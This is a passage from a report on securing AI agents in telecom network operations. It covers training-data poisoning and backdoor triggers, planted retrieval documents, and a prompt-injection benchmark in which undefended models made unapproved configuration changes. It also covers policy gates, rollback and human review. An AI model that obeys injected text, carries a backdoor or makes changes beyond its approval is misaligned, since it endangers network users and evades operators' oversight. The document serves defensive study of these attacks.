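| Labels | Engineers or an outside labelling company | Record the wrong cause | When a second person labels the same tickets |
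| Retrieval store | Staff who manage the documents and the search index | Add a false procedure or hide the correct one | When an engineer opens the document behind an answer |
| Live telemetry | Equipment, its suppliers and the collection software | Send false counters | When an independent measurement disagrees |
| Operator feedback | Engineers, and anyone using their accounts | Approve wrong diagnoses | After the next training round, if the tests cover that fault |

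The damage is easier to undo at some of these stages than at others. False telemetry stops misleading the model once the false readings stop. A false procedure does harm until someone removes it from the retrieval store. A false label is harder to undo, because deleting the ticket doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. The operator has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

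According to ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (GR SAI 002, 2021), data is most open to harmful changes, whether deliberate or accidental, during labelling and other processing, because people need access to the raw data to do this work. Outsourcing this work adds risk, particularly when one contractor handles data for several companies.

### ETSI's account of the attacks

ETSI sorts data by where it comes from. Data may come from sensors or from existing records such as log files, and it may be public or private, real or synthetic, and new or reused. The fault-diagnosis model uses nearly all of these kinds, and ETSI considers none of them immune to attack.

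Attackers can change the data in several ways, which need different levels of access:

- **Label modification** attaches a wrong answer to a true record. For example, someone could change the cause on the router ticket from "wrong address range" to "faulty software version".
- **Data injection** adds new records. A customer can do this by filing tickets about faults that never happened.
- **Data modification** changes existing records, which requires full access to the training data.
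- **Reordering** changes only the sequence in which the model sees the records. ETSI describes the evidence that this can make a model worse as very recent.

Some of these attacks make the model less accurate. Others create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An operator is more likely to notice a loss of accuracy than a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally in ordinary tests.

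In 2021 ETSI knew of no published case in which a compromised data supply chain had done substantial damage, but it found related incidents. In one, people sent a malware-scanning website many near-identical files, apparently to get them classified as ransomware, though most of the files couldn't run. An attacker could flood a ticket system in the same way. In an experiment with medical data, a fairly small number of false records greatly changed the recommended dose of an anticoagulant for more than half of the patients.

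The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) reports, in supply-chain guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims. It names none of them, so the guidance gives little idea of how common these attacks are.

ETSI also looked for rules that dealt specifically with the security of AI data supply chains and found none. Data laws mostly protected privacy, and security standards treated AI as ordinary software. ETSI didn't think this was all bad, since ordinary security prevents many of these attacks. But it saw value in guidance written for AI data and recommended that it include five principles:

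1. Use hashes to check that data hasn't changed.
2. Retrain models with data that the organisation has verified itself or otherwise trusts.
3. Follow normal security practice, and give people access only to the data they need.
4. Keep logs at every stage, including records of how the model behaves.
5. Manage data and models like any other component from a supplier.

ETSI reissued the report in January 2025 as TR 104 048. Apart from a new opening sentence, its abstract repeats the 2021 scope almost word for word. The main visible change is institutional, as a permanent ETSI committee has taken over the work programme of the industry group that wrote the original (Cadzow, 2025, *Polish presidency AI workshop*). By then, the gap that ETSI found in 2021 had begun to close. For example, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has separate principles on supply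 chains and on documenting data.

### How few documents are enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the backdoors it tested, an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples even as the training set grows, so adding more clean data does little to dilute the poison. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more data.

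The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

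The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and the researchers could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and an increase of 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse.

With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

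$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{20\times 13\ \text{billion}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

The attacker's documents made up about 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, more than 20 times their share for the largest model, yet the attack was about equally effective on both. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of the largest model's data would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of this length.

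Souly and colleagues got similar results with a trigger that made an existing model switch from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In these tests, the trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model still did well on standard tests.

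The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to an operator that trains a model on its own tickets. It casts doubt on one piece of advice in *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that this did little to stop a backdoor.

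The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and many current models are far bigger. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors from their main experiment would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also didn't try complex behaviours, such as getting an agent to propose a harmful repair for one type of router, which might take more documents.

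Nor did they get any poisoned documents into a real company's training data. An attacker would have to do that first.

### Getting false text into public data

The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe two cheap ways to tamper with the data. The first works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. If the owner of a listed website lets its domain expire, someone else can buy the domain and change the content at that address. An attacker could often gain enough control of a dataset to tamper with it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60.

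The second affects sites such as Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. An attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made, so that the copy includes them even if other editors soon remove them from the site. Researchers estimated that as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia was vulnerable. Souly and colleagues cite a calculation that this would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical training dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share of poisoned text in the training data of their largest model.

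The people who compile a dataset can make both attacks harder. If they publish a hash of each item, anyone who later downloads the dataset can discard items that have changed. Wikipedia could copy its pages in a random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. These measures still depend on reviewers who can recognise a false edit.

Software collects some datasets from the web, and no one reviews them. For these, the agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many sites. This would work poorly for telecom, because a correct explanation of a rare router fault may appear on only one page, and dozens of sites may carry the same outdated manual.

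An operator that downloads a finished model can't do any of this itself. The agencies recommend asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. This certificate is useful, but it covers only what the supplier knows. The agencies call filtering web data a "best-effort endeavor" and say that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

### False documents in the retrieval store

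An attacker who can edit the retrieval store can tamper with the system without influencing its training. A single altered or planted document can be enough if the search returns it at the right moment.

Suppose the operator's procedure for restoring an address range tells engineers to check first that no other site now uses it. An attacker adds a copy without that step. The two versions are almost identical, so the search may return either. If the model follows the attacker's copy, it can write a change that reconnects the twelve base stations but sends another site's traffic to the wrong place.

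Attacks using documents like these worked against about half of the 17 models in the tests mentioned earlier. Those tests didn't use an operator's procedures, so they can't show how often an attack that inserts a false repair step would succeed.

The false procedure is easier to remove from a retrieval store than from a trained model, because once staff find and delete it, searches no longer return it. This is a good reason to keep facts that change often, such as address ranges and software versions, in the retrieval store and out of the training data. The operator would still have to check whether the agent had copied the procedure into its memory, and whether engineers had approved answers based on it that later went into training.

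Each document the system can retrieve should list its owner, its approval date and the software versions it applies to. The retrieval software can then exclude documents without these details. An attacker using a document owner's account could supply all of these details, so a second person should approve any change to a procedure that an agent may act on.

### Downloaded models and adapters

A downloaded model can be dangerous in two separate ways. The file may contain malicious code, or the model may have learned malicious behaviour.

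Code is the more familiar problem, because some file formats allow it to run when software opens the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research that found people were still uploading such files to popular sharing platforms, where security checks didn't flag them. The centre recommends formats that can't contain executable code, which rarely have significant drawbacks.

A safer format doesn't prevent the second problem, because it can store a poisoned model as easily as a clean one. A poisoned model's weights, the values of its parameters, look like any other numbers, so the operator has to test how the model behaves. But a test that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal a backdoor.

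An adapter is a small file of extra weights that specialises a model for one job, such as reading a certain supplier's alarms. If the operator checks a base model and later adds someone else's adapter, the base model's hash stays the same, but the combination may behave differently. The Australian centre recommends a registry of approved model versions. With adapters, the registry would need to list each approved combination, and the operator would have to test each one.

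### Software packages, connectors and suppliers

The software around the model may be easier to attack. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library so that it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software without users' knowledge. Attackers also publish malicious packages with names that resemble popular ones, so that someone who mistypes a name installs the wrong package. A malicious package on an agent's server in an operations centre could steal router passwords.

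A connector may be a package that runs on the operator's own server or a service that a supplier runs. The operator can check a package before installing it, but a supplier can change its service without sending the operator any file to check. The operator could ask for a contract term that requires notice of changes. It could also compare the tool descriptions with the approved ones each day and suspend the connector if they differ. These measures would not detect a service that returned false results without changing its descriptions.

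AT&T's warning about outside software suppliers shows that operators know they depend on others. GSMA's *Mobile Telecom Security Landscape Blog* listed data poisoning among the threats to AI in May 2024 and discussed inventories of AI components. In *AI agent libraries risk becoming telecom's new OSS trap*, Daws (2026) worries about lock-in. "OSS" here most likely means operations support systems, the management software that operators have long found hard to replace. He sees the main risk in "the bus", presumably the software that connects the agents, rather than in the AI model. Lock-in is a security problem too, because an operator that can't leave a supplier may have to keep using a compromised component.

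Open-source components reduce that dependence, since the operator can inspect the code and keep a fixed copy. But open weights don't necessarily come with the training data, and there may be nobody responsible for warning users about flaws. With a commercial supplier, the operator can write audit rights and incident reporting into the contract, though it may see less of how the product works.

### What a signature proves

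A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single character almost certainly produces a different code. A digital signature links the code to whoever holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Let $d$ be the original record, $H$ the hash function and $h=H(d)$ the code that the engineer signed. Later, someone receives a record $d'$. They accept it only if the signature on $h$ is valid and

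$$H(d')=h$$

Suppose an engineer finds that a wrong address range caused a router fault, writes this on the ticket and signs it. The next day, someone changes the cause to "faulty software version". The ticket's hash no longer matches the one the engineer signed, so the training software discards the ticket.

Now suppose the engineer blames the software from the start, by mistake or on purpose. Nobody changes the ticket after she signs it, so the check passes every time. The model learns to answer this kind of fault by going back to an older software version, which may have known security flaws.

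| Cause on the ticket when signed | Later change | Result of the check | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | Passes | The model learns the true cause |
| True | Someone changes it to a false cause | Fails | The software discards the ticket |
| False | None | Passes | The model learns the false cause |
| False | Someone corrects it but doesn't sign it again | Fails | The software discards a true ticket |

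So the check shows only whether the record has changed since the engineer signed it. The last row shows why the NSA, CISA and the FBI want everyone who revises data to sign the new version. An attacker who steals a signing key can also defeat the check by signing false records.

ETSI recommends that operators sign the processing steps, training settings, random starting values, resulting weights and test results, as well as the original data. They can limit the work with a hash tree, which combines many hashes into one and needs only one signature. In a tree that joins hashes in pairs, a checker needs about 20 other hashes to verify one ticket out of a million.

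Proving that the signed data really produced the finished model is much harder, because the checker has to repeat the whole training process. ETSI suggests that repeating some of the steps may be enough for ordinary uses, but warns that a strong attacker would probably get past such a check. Suppose an attacker tampered with 10 of 10,000 training steps and the operator rechecks 100 at random. The chance of missing all 10 is about

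$$0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$$

ETSI therefore suggests that high-risk applications may need the full check. An operator would have the resources to run it on a small fine-tuned model, but not on the large model it downloaded.

### Source records and inventories

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and who changed it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend keeping these records in a signed database that only allows additions, so nobody can secretly rewrite them. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the operator should stop and audit the database.

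Like a signature, a record of where data came from can be accurate even when the data is false. The record is mainly useful after an incident. If the operator learns that a labelling contractor was dishonest, it can find every ticket the contractor labelled and every model trained on those tickets. Without the record, it might have to discard the whole dataset.

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a product, and an AI bill of materials can add the models and their training data sources. If a library is reported to be compromised, the operator can check this inventory to see which agents use that library. The inventory doesn't show that a component is safe, and it becomes misleading if staff add an adapter without recording it.

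### Searching the data for poison

Dataset analysis is a way to find false records directly. One method, outlier detection, removes records that differ too much from trusted ones. Another, which ETSI calls "reject on negative impact", removes records that make the model less accurate. A third compares data from different sources. If one contractor attributes 60 per cent of faults to software and everyone else attributes 10 per cent, that contractor's tickets are worth checking.

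Poisoned records seem able to do considerable harm to a language model even when they look normal, although ETSI writes that they have to lie outside the normal range to have much effect. A ticket with a false diagnosis can look ordinary, and *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites newer methods for making triggers that conventional defences struggle to detect. Rejecting records that reduce accuracy is also unlikely to catch a backdoor, because the poisoned models in the fine-tuning tests remained accurate on ordinary questions.

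Routine data cleaning helps against careless attackers. Software that removes duplicates would catch 250 copies of the same ticket, but not 250 tickets that make the same false claim in different words. An operator could also check a sample of tickets against the configuration changes that ended the faults. This is slow, but unlike the statistical methods, it tests whether the labels are true.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests training several models on different data and investigating when their results differ. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest combining several distinct models and using the answer most of them give, so that a single poisoned model doesn't determine the result. Both methods work only if some of the models are unpoisoned. If the operator built them all on the same downloaded base model, they could all inherit a backdoor from it and give the same wrong answer.

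### Training without pooling the data

Federated learning lets several operators train a model together without showing each other their tickets. Each operator trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns the updated model, and the process repeats.

ETSI reports that this can reduce the effect of poisoned data in some cases, because each participant controls only part of the training set. But a dishonest participant can also falsify the changes it sends. Suppose four operators want to raise a certain weight by 0.1, and a fifth reports that it should fall by 0.9. If the server takes a simple average, the result is

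$$\frac{4\times 0.1-0.9}{5}=-0.1$$

One participant has reversed the result of the other four. The server could use the median instead, which would be 0.1. However, an honest operator with an unusual network may also send unusual changes, and a method that ignores outliers would ignore those as well.

Federated learning makes training data harder to inspect and doesn't verify its quality. It doesn't guarantee privacy either, because the weight updates can reveal information about the tickets used in training. It offers little protection against poisoning for a single operator that already holds all its own tickets.

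### Is it drift or an attack?

A model can also get worse without tampering. Data drift occurs when the data a model receives stops resembling the data it learned from. In telecom, this happens whenever an operator installs a new type of base station or changes how its network is organised. ETSI's 2021 report concentrates on manipulation, whereas the NSA, CISA and the FBI treat drift as a separate major risk.

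The agencies' rule of thumb is that a slow decline in performance is more likely to be caused by drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to be caused by someone attacking the model.

A sudden change in the data can have an innocent cause. For example, a supplier's software update might switch a traffic counter from megabits to kilobits, making every reading a thousand times larger overnight. An attacker can also avoid sudden changes by working slowly. A contractor who mislabelled one ticket a day would add 365 false labels in a year. ETSI warns that attackers can also shift what an outlier filter treats as normal over time. A backdoor might not affect performance until its trigger appears.

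The change log is often a better guide to the cause of a decline than the speed of the decline. If the trouble began with a software update, engineers can check what that update changed. They can also test the model on a fixed set of past faults with confirmed causes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that this test is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data too, so the operator should store the test set separately from the training data.

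Operators need to tell drift from poisoning because the two call for opposite responses. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. If that data is poisoned, retraining makes the problem worse, and the operator should instead stop training and return to a version of the model from before the attack. The operator can do this only if it has kept the older versions and knows which data went into each one.

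## Which safeguards stop a misled model from harming the network?

The safeguard with the best published results on network agents is a policy gate, ordinary software that checks a proposed tool call against trusted records before the call runs. In *NetInjectBench*, the benchmark from July 2026, a gate stopped every unsafe action in 240 attack trials. Without a defence, more than four in five of those trials led to an unsafe action. AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text before the model reads it, whereas a gate still works after a false ticket has misled the model. But the gate in *NetInjectBench* checks only whether somebody approved a change, so an operator needs other safeguards to check whether the change is right.

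### Seven settings, the same attacks

NetInjectBench gives a model an engineer's task and a piece of operational text, and the model chooses one tool call. The call can read counters, fetch logs, search the written procedures, look up the network map, open an incident ticket or change a configuration. The tools are mock-ups, so the calls don't affect a real network.

Of the 130 scenarios, 80 are attacks, 40 are harmless tasks and 10 are genuine, approved changes. Half of the attacks are crude instructions to ignore the rules. The others imitate things an engineer might see, such as a manager's approval or an urgent notice from a supplier. The researchers ran every scenario on three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B), for a total of 240 attack trials.

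The main unsafe action was changing a configuration without a verified approval. In some scenarios, looking up the network map was also unsafe because the map is sensitive.

| Safeguard | What it does | Unsafe actions, crude attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs whatever the model requests | 67.50% | 97.50% | 82.50% |
| Safety prompt | Tells the model that operational text is untrusted and that changes need a verified approval | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% |
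| Self-reminder | Repeats the warning after the text | 10.83% | 32.50% | 21.67% |
| Marked text | Puts markers around the untrusted text | 8.33% | 28.33% | 18.33% |
| Second model as judge | Asks the same model to review the tool call without seeing the text | 5.00% | 15.00% | 10.00% |
| Static block | Refuses every configuration change | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| Policy gate | Compares the tool call with trusted records | 0% | 0% | 0 of 240 |

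The warnings helped a lot on average, but their effect depended on the model. With the safety prompt, Llama took an unsafe action in 3.75 per cent of attack trials and Qwen in 63.75 per cent. Even with the judge, Qwen's rate was 28.75 per cent, while Llama's was zero. An operator that switched models could therefore lose most of its protection even if it kept the same prompt.

No operator could use the static block, despite its good results in this table. It blocks the configuration tool even when a change has been approved, so it stopped all 30 trials of approved changes, and an agent behind it could never repair the router. Of the 198 unsafe actions that the undefended models took, the block stopped the 186 configuration changes but let through all 12 requests for the network map.

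The gate allowed all 30 approved changes. The researchers didn't test the judge on these, and it might have done badly because it has no access to the approval records and so can't distinguish a genuine change from an invented one.

### A forged approval and a genuine one

Suppose an attacker submits a ticket requesting a change to the router that serves the twelve base stations. The ticket cites a real change request, but for a different router. The agent accepts the ticket as valid and requests the change. The gate then checks the record in the operator's change-management system, where staff file and approve changes, without reading the ticket.

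Suppose an engineer has found the mistyped address range. She files a request to restore 10.20.0.0/16 on the router between 2:00 and 4:00 a.m., and a colleague approves it. The agent requests this change at 2:30 a.m.

| What the gate checks | Forged approval | Genuine approval |
|---|---|---|
| Change request number | Present | Present |
| Approval status | Approved | Approved |
| Maintenance window | Open | Open |
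| Tool | Matches | Matches |
| Device | The record names another router | Matches |
| Patch (the exact change) | The record contains a different change | Matches |
| Decision | Block | Run |

The gate blocks a change if it finds even one mismatch, and runs a harmless tool call instead, starting with a search of the logs. In a separate test of these rules, the gate passed all 10 valid records and blocked all 90 altered ones, which each had one or two wrong fields.

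The same check catches some accidental errors. If the model wrote 10.20.0.0/17, the patch wouldn't match the record and the gate would stop it. But if the engineer had typed /17 into the request and her colleague had missed it, the gate would run the wrong change as approved.

### Where the gate's protection ends

The zero is less surprising than it looks. The benchmark counts a configuration change as unsafe when it lacks a matching approval, and the gate blocks changes that lack a matching approval. The same researchers designed both. Their result shows that the software follows its rules whatever the model believes, which is worth knowing, but it couldn't easily have come out differently. (Nor does zero in 240 trials mean that the true failure rate is zero.)

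The evidence that the gate does not interfere with ordinary work is more informative. With the gate in place, the agent did something useful in 238 of 240 attack trials and 118 of 120 harmless ones. However, fetching the logs often counted as useful, so this standard was easy to meet.

The researchers assume that nobody has tampered with the approval records. An attacker who can edit them can get any change through. The records can also be corrupted in less obvious ways. For example, if the agent drafts the change requests itself and a busy engineer approves them based on the agent's summary, a false ticket can lead to a genuine approval.

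Each trial also ends after one tool call. A real agent takes many steps, and a safe step, such as fetching logs, can bring in malicious text that affects a later step. The gate would still check any configuration change, but it might not detect an agent copying parts of the network map into a ticket that a customer can read.

The models are small, and each answered every scenario once, with settings that make answers repeatable. Larger models might do much better with warnings alone. These limits matter less for the gate, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

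Somebody has to approve the exact change before the agent requests it, and on the night of the router fault, no such approval exists. The agent can find the cause in a minute, but then it has to wait for an engineer.

### What each of the other layers catches

Other safeguards check the agent's permissions, the change itself, or the network after the change. The table shows how each applies to the router example.

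| Safeguard | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A command for a router outside the agent's area | A wrong command for a router inside it |
| Syntax check | A command the router doesn't have | A valid but wrong address range |
| Formal check of the configuration | An address range that leaves six stations cut off | A router that crashes under heavy load |
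| Trial on a copy of the network | Routers that stop exchanging routes after the change | A fault that appears only with real traffic |
| Staged rollout | The same wrong change on 300 similar routers | Damage from the first router |
| Automatic rollback | A change after which traffic drops | A failure that nobody measures |
| Logging | The cause of a failure, in time to prevent a second one | Everything, at the moment it happens |

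Published measurements exist for only some of these safeguards. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much weaker evidence for agents that make changes. They propose a written contract for each level of their authority ladder, listing the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must collect, the limits on its steps, and the duties for rollout, rollback and audit.

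### Limiting what the agent can touch

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. In *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026) suggest registering each agent as a separate user under NACM, a standard set of access rules for network configuration that network equipment already supports. The rules specify which settings on which devices the agent may read, create, update or delete. An agent that diagnoses radio faults could not then change a transport router, even if a misleading ticket led it to try.

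In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) give every router its own agent. Their system, EvidenceNet, puts ordinary software between each agent and the network. The software blocks commands for any router but the agent's own, as well as commands that change settings when the agent has presented them as reads.

Narrow permissions can make diagnosis harder, because an agent that sees only one router can't tell whether a route has reached the others. They also don't stop agents from sending unnecessary commands to the routers they can access. Zhang and colleagues injected three faults, each in a single router, and tested each fault three times with one round of repairs allowed. All nine runs ended with a working network, but in every run the agents sent commands to all three routers. Some of those commands may have repeated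 existing settings. An operator could prevent this by granting write permission for one router at a time, once the diagnosis points to it.

### Checking a change before it runs

A syntax check is the simplest test of a change. For many devices, the accepted settings are described in a language called YANG, and software can check a proposed configuration against that description. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), a third of a model's configurations had valid YANG syntax at first. After up to five rounds of feedback from the checker, the model corrected 87.5 per cent of the errors.

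Of the configurations that then passed the check, 77 per cent could go onto the test network without errors. The rest had ordinary configuration mistakes that a syntax checker cannot detect, such as inconsistent addresses, missing settings for some devices and missing rules to block traffic.

A formal checker such as Batfish tests whether traffic would still meet the network's requirements. The best evidence that this works is the Batfish tests described earlier, which covered Qwen3.5-9B as well as GPT-5 mini. Asadli and colleagues found that access to the checker reduced Qwen3.5-9B's regression rate from 5.6 to 2.9 per cent. Its fix score rose slightly, from 18.6 to 20.0 per cent, whereas GPT-5 mini's fell.

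In those tests, the model could consult Batfish and then submit any change, regardless of the result. An operator could make the check compulsory and refuse any change that breaks a requirement. Regressions on the listed requirements would fall to zero, as long as the calculation was accurate. The agent would complete fewer repairs, since some that fix eight requirements would break two others and be refused. Asadli and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis can't diagnose brief disruptions or performance problems.

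Testing a configuration on a copy of the network can reveal some problems that a calculation misses, because the copy runs the routers' software. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes software that builds a small copy of the network, applies the proposed configuration, and tests whether neighbouring routers connect and whether chosen endpoints can reach each other. If something fails, the software sends a report to the model, rebuilds the copy and tries the next version.

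Large copies of a network take a lot of computing power, and *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) notes that simulation lacks the guarantees of a formal check. A trial covers only the cases somebody tried. The change that brought down Rogers might have passed a trial on a small copy, because the core routers crashed under a volume of routing information that a small copy wouldn't have produced. Some suppliers and operators want a digital twin, a more faithful copy that they keep up to date. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture*, propose connecting a twin to agents so that the agents can examine the impact of a change in advance.

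### Predicting harm from inside the model

Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute in Berlin and Nokia Bell Labs have tried to recognise harmful commands from the model's internal activity. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, ran ten models through 4,500 repair attempts on a small emulated network. They scored each command by how it changed the number of repairs still needed:

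$$a=d_{\text{before}}-d_{\text{after}}-1$$

Suppose two things in the network are broken. A command that fixes one scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. A command that only reads the network's state scores −1, and one that breaks a third thing scores −2.

The researchers then trained detectors to predict, before a command ran, whether the network would be worse off at some point within three actions. A detector that used the command, the visible state of the network and the model's confidence missed 15.5% of harmful cases. The best detector, which missed 9.5%, measured how much each of the model's attention heads (the parts that determine which earlier text the model draws on) had contributed to the command.

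This is an improvement, but it's too weak to serve as a gate. The detector missed about one harmful case in ten, even on a network with a single router and no attacker. It was less reliable for kinds of fault that weren't in its training data. It also needs access to the model's internal values, which operators don't get with most commercial models.

The study also shows that a list of forbidden commands isn't enough, because the same command could repair the network in one state and damage it in another.

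### Rolling out a change in stages

In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to one router, waits, and extends it to others only if the first still works. This is the main protection against an agent that makes the same mistake on every router of a certain type. It can't prevent the first failure, and it offers little protection when the change is to one central device that all traffic passes through.

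The order of the stages also matters. Even if the old and new configurations are both sound, traffic can get lost while half of the routers have one and half have the other. Bilal and colleagues describe managing this transition as harder than finding the new configuration.

Staged rollout works only if the stages resemble each other, and the sixth phase of Rogers's upgrade was unlike the first five. None of the agent studies here measured staged rollout on a network. Zhang and colleagues list it as something their prototype doesn't do.

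### Finding out whether the change worked

A router can accept a command without doing what the operator wanted. Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 command sequences written by agents. The network ended up in the right state in 32 cases and the wrong one in 13. Records of the commands couldn't confirm any of the 32 successes. EvidenceNet, which collected fresh observations from the routers after each change, classified all 45 cases correctly.

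EvidenceNet checks for success against a list, written in advance, of the observations that would prove it. Each entry specifies which router to query and what the response must contain. Any later change invalidates all earlier observations. The researchers tested this in 27 trials with evidence that was out of date, swapped, or from the wrong router. EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected the evidence in all 27, while a method that checked only its content accepted it every time, including in nine trials where the network had since failed.

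The researchers also asked two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, to review 24 files of evidence containing four kinds of visible defect, such as an observation that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted every file. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24, though the researchers had written its rules for these kinds of defect. When an operator can describe a defect precisely, it should write a rule instead of asking a second model to look for it.

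The researchers used small emulated networks and assumed that routers report their state accurately. The list of observations also has to include the right things. At Optus, the firewall upgrade would have passed a check that covered only ordinary calls.

### Undoing a change

With automatic rollback, software monitors the network after a change and restores the previous configuration if service gets worse. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends making rollback a tested procedure. The operator should store everything it needs to return to the earlier state, including the versions of the tools and any steps for restoring data. It should also identify in advance which actions have effects it can't reverse, and control those actions more strictly. For example, restoring Optus's firewall to its earlier state would have let new emergency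 calls through, but it couldn't have undone the failure of the 455 calls already attempted.

A bad change can also cut the connection that the rollback needs, as Rogers's engineers discovered. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment, has an optional feature that lets the router undo such a change itself. The router applies the change provisionally and returns to the old configuration unless it receives a confirmation within a set time, ten minutes by default. If the change has cut the router off, no confirmation arrives and the router recovers without help.

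There is little evidence on how well agents' changes can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found rollback in 27 of 435 works and no measurements of recovery. *Cordon* (2026) measured recovery in 15 trials and undid an agent's changes to files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. A network would take longer to recover because, after a router restores its settings, its neighbours must relearn routes and phones must reconnect.

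Rollback also depends on knowing what the agent did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes how a change can succeed while its confirmation gets lost. The agent then assumes the change failed and tries again. Restoring an address range twice does no harm, but repeating a command to move 10 per cent of a cell's capacity to another network slice moves too much. Other software has long dealt with this by checking the current state before retrying, and by numbering each request so that the equipment ignores repeats. The log should record both attempts and be kept where the agent can't edit it.

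### Asking an engineer

In Cui and colleagues' framework, the agent produces a configuration, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and the reasons for its proposal. Software then checks the YANG syntax and the agent's permissions, and sends any configuration that fails back to the agent. Only configurations that pass go to an engineer, who is the last step in the process.

A human reviewer checks whether each proposal serves its purpose, complies with the rules and creates a security problem. She can approve, reject, modify or defer it. The system shows her what would probably happen if she did nothing and warns her if the data was incomplete. It records her decision, the time, the agent's identity and the command that finally ran. Each proposal should have a risk level, and a person must have the final say on high-impact changes.

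The document looks more official than it is, because anyone can submit a draft in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. As of version 02, dated 1 July 2026, Cui and colleagues had published it as individuals, and no IETF group had adopted it. It expires on 2 January 2027 unless they update it. An earlier version briefly appeared to have a research group's backing. According to that version's history, IETF's *A Framework for LLM-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a co-chair approved it by mistake in March 2025, and the group set it aside the same day. It expired that September.

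The draft requires the audit record to include the risk level, but the data format in its appendix has no field for it. The format also has no way to record that an engineer deferred a decision.

A bigger concern is that the system would set the risk level partly by the agent's confidence, and a model misled by a false ticket may be very confident. The system would also consider how often the operator has had to undo similar changes, so a run of successes could lower the risk level, as happened at Rogers.

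### Do engineers catch bad proposals?

People who supervise a usually reliable machine can come to accept its suggestions without checking them, a tendency known as automation bias. Cui and colleagues list automation bias and time pressure as open questions but give no data. Direct measurements of how often network engineers approve an agent's harmful proposals are hard to find, and NetInjectBench didn't test human approval.

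An engineer who reviews an agent's proposals may well miss the bad ones. If the agent proposes 200 changes a day and one is bad, she has to find it among 199 good ones. At ten minutes each, proper checks would take more than 33 hours a day, the work of over four people. In one shift, she can spend only a little over two minutes on each. The cloud study also found that agents often add accurate details to an attacker's false explanation, so the proposal that most needs checking may also look well researched.

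An operator could measure how often its engineers approve bad proposals by adding known bad ones to the queue. It could also show engineers the original alarms and the two configurations before showing them the agent's recommendation, so that they form their own view first.

Waiting for approval can also be dangerous during an outage. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to reach a computer and read the proposal, people near the twelve base stations may be unable to call an ambulance during that time. This is partly why operators want closed loops. *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another individual draft, presents agents as the way from Level 3 autonomy to Level 4.

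### Which changes can run without one?

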